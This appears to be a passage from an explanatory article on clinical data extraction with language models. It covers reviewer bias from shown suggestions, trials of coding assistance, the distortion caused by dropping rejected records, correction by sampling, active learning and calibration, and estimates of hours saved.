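Suggestions also made the clinicians less likely to look for other terms. Clinicians with suggestions marked a median of 58% of the terms the software had left unmarked, compared with 74% for those without. All the participants who had suggestions believed the suggestions made the remaining terms easier to mark. Only three people worked without suggestions in this experiment, but the drop also appears when the clinicians are compared with their own earlier results.

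A correct suggestion reduced the median time per label from 7 seconds to 5, while a wrong one added about 5 seconds on average, so suggestions save time only if more than about 71% are right. Among the rejected doses, 82% are right, so a reviewer would save an average of less than a second per dose.

Two randomized trials measured speed in hospital coding. Chomutare and colleagues gave coders a tool that suggested five to seven codes per summary. The tool cut the median time by 46% on long summaries but made no significant difference on short ones. Accuracy was 5 to 10 percentage points higher with the tool, but this difference could be due to chance.

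The 46% saving is probably too high, because the two groups of coders differed. The long summaries were in Swedish, and six of the nine coders who worked on them without the tool were Norwegian, whereas five of the six who had the tool were Swedish. When the groups swapped for the short summaries, the mostly Swedish group was slightly faster even without the tool. If the tool saves the same proportion of time on both kinds of summary, the medians imply a saving of about 27%.

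The other trial ran for 13 weeks at a hospital in Taiwan, where ten certified coders processed 10,688 discharge summaries. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, report that coding was faster with each of three models than without help, with no loss of accuracy. The share of summaries coded with AI rose from 37% in October to 91% in December, so most of the unaided coding came from the early weeks, and practice may explain part of the gain. The models' quality doesn't explain the differences in speed, since the largest time saving came with PubMedGPT-2, which had an F1 score of 0.528 on the trial's records, while the best model scored 0.754. Coding was also faster with a model that scored 0.222.

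Other studies found little harm from showing a draft. For *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists corrected a language model's draft annotations of cancer reports, then annotated 196 of the cases again without the draft. Their agreement with each other barely changed, which suggests that the drafts hadn't led them to the same answers, although they may have remembered some cases. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, which covers 2,100 pathology reports, reports that annotation was faster and of similar quality with a draft, but that the result depends on the tool. Neither study tested only cases that were difficult for the software, where more of the drafts would be wrong.

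A team can't detect this bias by counting corrections, because there may be few corrections either when the model's guesses are good or when reviewers have stopped checking. *ROBoto2* (2025) makes this point about a tool that helps assess clinical trials. Levy and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the suggestions and alerting reviewers who accept one, which would also measure the bias. Another solution, which *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used for non-medical text, is to show reviewers the model's answer only after they have given their own, so that they can reconsider any disagreement. This gives up most of the time saved, so it suits fields where a wrong value could have serious consequences, and samples that a team uses to measure error.

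### When nobody reads them

A research group short of time may leave out the rejected records. This can distort a rate even if every accepted answer is right, as with the registries' reports on metastasis, and it can also distort associations.

Swaminathan, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Extraction and validation of patient housing and food insecurity status*, provide an unusually clear view of this. The Stanford group selected patients whose notes contained phrases such as "food bank" or "shelter", and trained classifiers to find those who lacked secure food or housing. They set two thresholds for each classifier, using the costs from their glioblastoma survey. They then applied the food classifier to 4,337 patients whose charts nobody had labelled:

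| | Accepted as "no" | Accepted as "yes" | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 2,360 | 395 | 1,582 |
| Diabetes | 12% | 34% | 26% |
| Heart disease | 0.7% | 12% | 9% |
| Needed an interpreter | 11% | 33% | 27% |

The classifier rejected 36% of all patients but 69% of those with heart disease. The software identified food insecurity in 14% of the accepted patients, compared with 29% in the group's first labelled sample, which was random. A researcher who dropped the rejected patients would therefore report about half the likely rate.

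Associations also change when the software rejects records. In the labelled charts, 11% of patients with food insecurity had heart disease, compared with 4% of the others. Among the patients the software accepted, the figures were 12% and 0.7%. Swaminathan and colleagues treat the similar direction of such associations as support for their predictions, but this association is much stronger among the accepted patients. One likely reason is that the software accepts the clearest positive and negative cases and rejects the uncertain ones. The labelled charts are an imperfect standard because the group chose nearly half of them from cases where the model was unsure.

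The housing classifier had 100% precision on the test charts, but the published rates imply that, of 88 patients with insecure housing, it found only 8, missed 8 and rejected the charts of the other 72. The reported sensitivity of 0.50 is based only on the 16 patients whose charts it accepted.

Dropping records can also weaken an association. Suppose software reads smoking status from the notes of 1,000 patients. Patients with lung disease have long notes with conflicting smoking histories, so the software rejects 60% of the smokers among them, 20% of the other smokers, and 10% of all non-smokers. It classifies the rest correctly.

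| | Lung disease | No lung disease | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Smokers | 150 (30%) | 50 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Accepted patients | 375 | 445 | 820 |
| Smokers among accepted | 60 (16%) | 40 (9%) | 100 (12%) |

Smoking is really three times as common among patients with lung disease, but in the accepted data it is only 1.8 times as common.

### Repairing the estimate with a sample

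To correct this, someone has to read some of the rejected records, but not all of them. If $p_A$ is the rate among accepted records and $p_R$ the rate in a random, hand-read sample of rejected ones, the overall rate is

$$p = c\,p_A + (1-c)\,p_R.$$

Suppose a reviewer reads 60 of the 180 rejected notes, chosen at random, and finds 33 smokers. Each note read represents three rejected notes, so the 180 contain about 99 smokers. Adding the 100 smokers from the accepted notes gives 199 in 1,000, or about 20%. Repeating the calculation separately for patients with and without lung disease brings the two rates back to about 30% and 10%. The equivalent in a regression is to weight each hand-read record by three and each accepted record by one.

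The sample's 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points, because the software has already settled the other 820 patients. If the reviewer instead read 60 notes drawn from all 1,000 patients, without using the software, the margin would be 10 points.

This assumes that the accepted answers are right. If they aren't, the team also needs a random sample of accepted answers, like the one the registries take for their 10% quality check. It also assumes that the rejected notes are chosen for review at random. If reviewers start with the short notes and stop when the money runs out, the notes they have read won't be representative. Shuffling the queue at the start avoids this problem, because the notes they have read when they stop will be a random sample.

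### Retraining on reviewed records

Each rejected record that a person labels can also improve the model. In *active learning*, a team deliberately labels the examples from which the model should learn most, often those it is least sure about. Swaminathan and colleagues combined this with selective prediction:

1. They labelled a random sample of charts and trained the classifier.
2. They set the two thresholds and applied the classifier to unlabelled charts.
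3. They selected 100 rejected charts from the middle of the range between the thresholds.
4. They labelled these, added them to the data and retrained, then repeated the process once.

For food insecurity, the two rounds added 182 usable charts, 103 of them positive. Finding 103 positives at the random sample's 29% rate would have taken about 355 charts. The group reports a 51% reduction in charts, but 182 is 51% of 355, so the reduction is 49%.

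The group found more positives, but the study can't show whether retraining improved the classifier. After each round, the group added 40% of the new charts to the test set. The AUROC for food insecurity fell from 0.91 to 0.83 over the three rounds, but the test set also became harder because it contained more and more charts that were difficult for an earlier version. A fixed, random test set would have separated the effect of retraining from the effect of harder charts.

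The group warns that active learning may also have made the model's probabilities wrong. By the end, 44% of the food training charts were positive, compared with probably about 28% of the unlabelled charts. If the two sets differed only in their share of positives, a chart scored 0.71, the final threshold for a "yes", would have about a 55% chance of being positive.

A team shouldn't set its threshold using only reviewed rejections. Suppose a system extracts 1,000 doses, accepts 700 and rejects 300. If the team calibrates on only the 300, it has no examples above the old threshold and can't measure how accurate the accepted doses are. Retraining changes the scores, so some of the 300 may now pass, but they are still a poor sample of everything that passes. They may make the system look worse than it is because they were difficult, or better because they exclude the confident mistakes among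 the 700 accepted doses. The simplest remedy is to set aside a random sample of all incoming records, label it in full and never train on it.

Showing reviewers the model's guesses can also create a feedback loop, as Levy and colleagues warn. If reviewers accept some wrong labels and overlook terms the model missed, a model retrained on their labels will learn those errors as correct answers. For records that will be used in training or calibration, it is safer to hide the guess, at least until the reviewer has answered.

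### Counting the hours

Automation saves the time that people would have spent on accepted records, but they still have to read some of those for calibration and audits. If a record takes $t$ hours to read, the yearly saving is

$$\text{hours saved} = t\,(cN - L - A),$$

where $N$ is the number of records, $L$ the accepted records that people label for calibration and $A$ those that they check in audits. Rejected records in the calibration sample add nothing, since someone would have read them anyway.

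Dai and colleagues report that coding one inpatient record in Taiwan takes 22 minutes on average. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 such records a year and software could accept 40% of them in full. To show an error rate below 1%, the hospital labels 1,312 accepted records, a sample large enough to allow for seven errors, and audits 100 a month.

| | Accepted records | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading avoided | 4,000 | 1,467 |
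| Calibration | 1,312 | −481 |
| Audits | 1,200 | −440 |
| Net saving, first year | 1,488 | 546 |

Coding everything by hand would take 3,667 hours, so 40% coverage saves only 15% of the work in the first year. With a 5% tolerance and three errors allowed, calibration needs just 153 accepted records, and the saving rises to 971 hours. The number of records affects the saving even more than the tolerance does. Calibration and audits would take the same time for 100,000 records, and the net saving would be about 13,700 hours. A hospital with 2,500 records a year would accept only 1,000 of them, too few to calibrate a 1% limit within the year.

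The estimate may be too high, because the records that software accepts are probably quicker to read than average. If they take 12 minutes each, the first-year saving for 10,000 records drops from 546 hours to 298. Building and running the software would reduce the saving further.

The hospital could instead have people read every record with the model's suggestions. If that saved 27% of the time, as the Scandinavian medians imply, the hospital would save about 990 hours. That is more than selective prediction saves in its first year at a 1% tolerance, and close to the 1,027 hours it would save in a later year without recalibration. The hospital could also combine the two by showing suggestions for the rejected records, though more of those suggestions would be wrong.

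Some studies report larger savings. *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* reports that AI cut the time needed for a well-defined task by more than 90% and found an outcome that human reviewers had missed. But the article presents the software as a complement to human review, and each record that a person checks reduces the saving. Chen and colleagues recommend that studies report minutes of review per document, how often reviewers accept the output, and how often someone has to redo the work. With those figures, a hospital could replace the assumed 22 minutes with its own number and recalculate the saving whenever a new version of the model needs recalibration.
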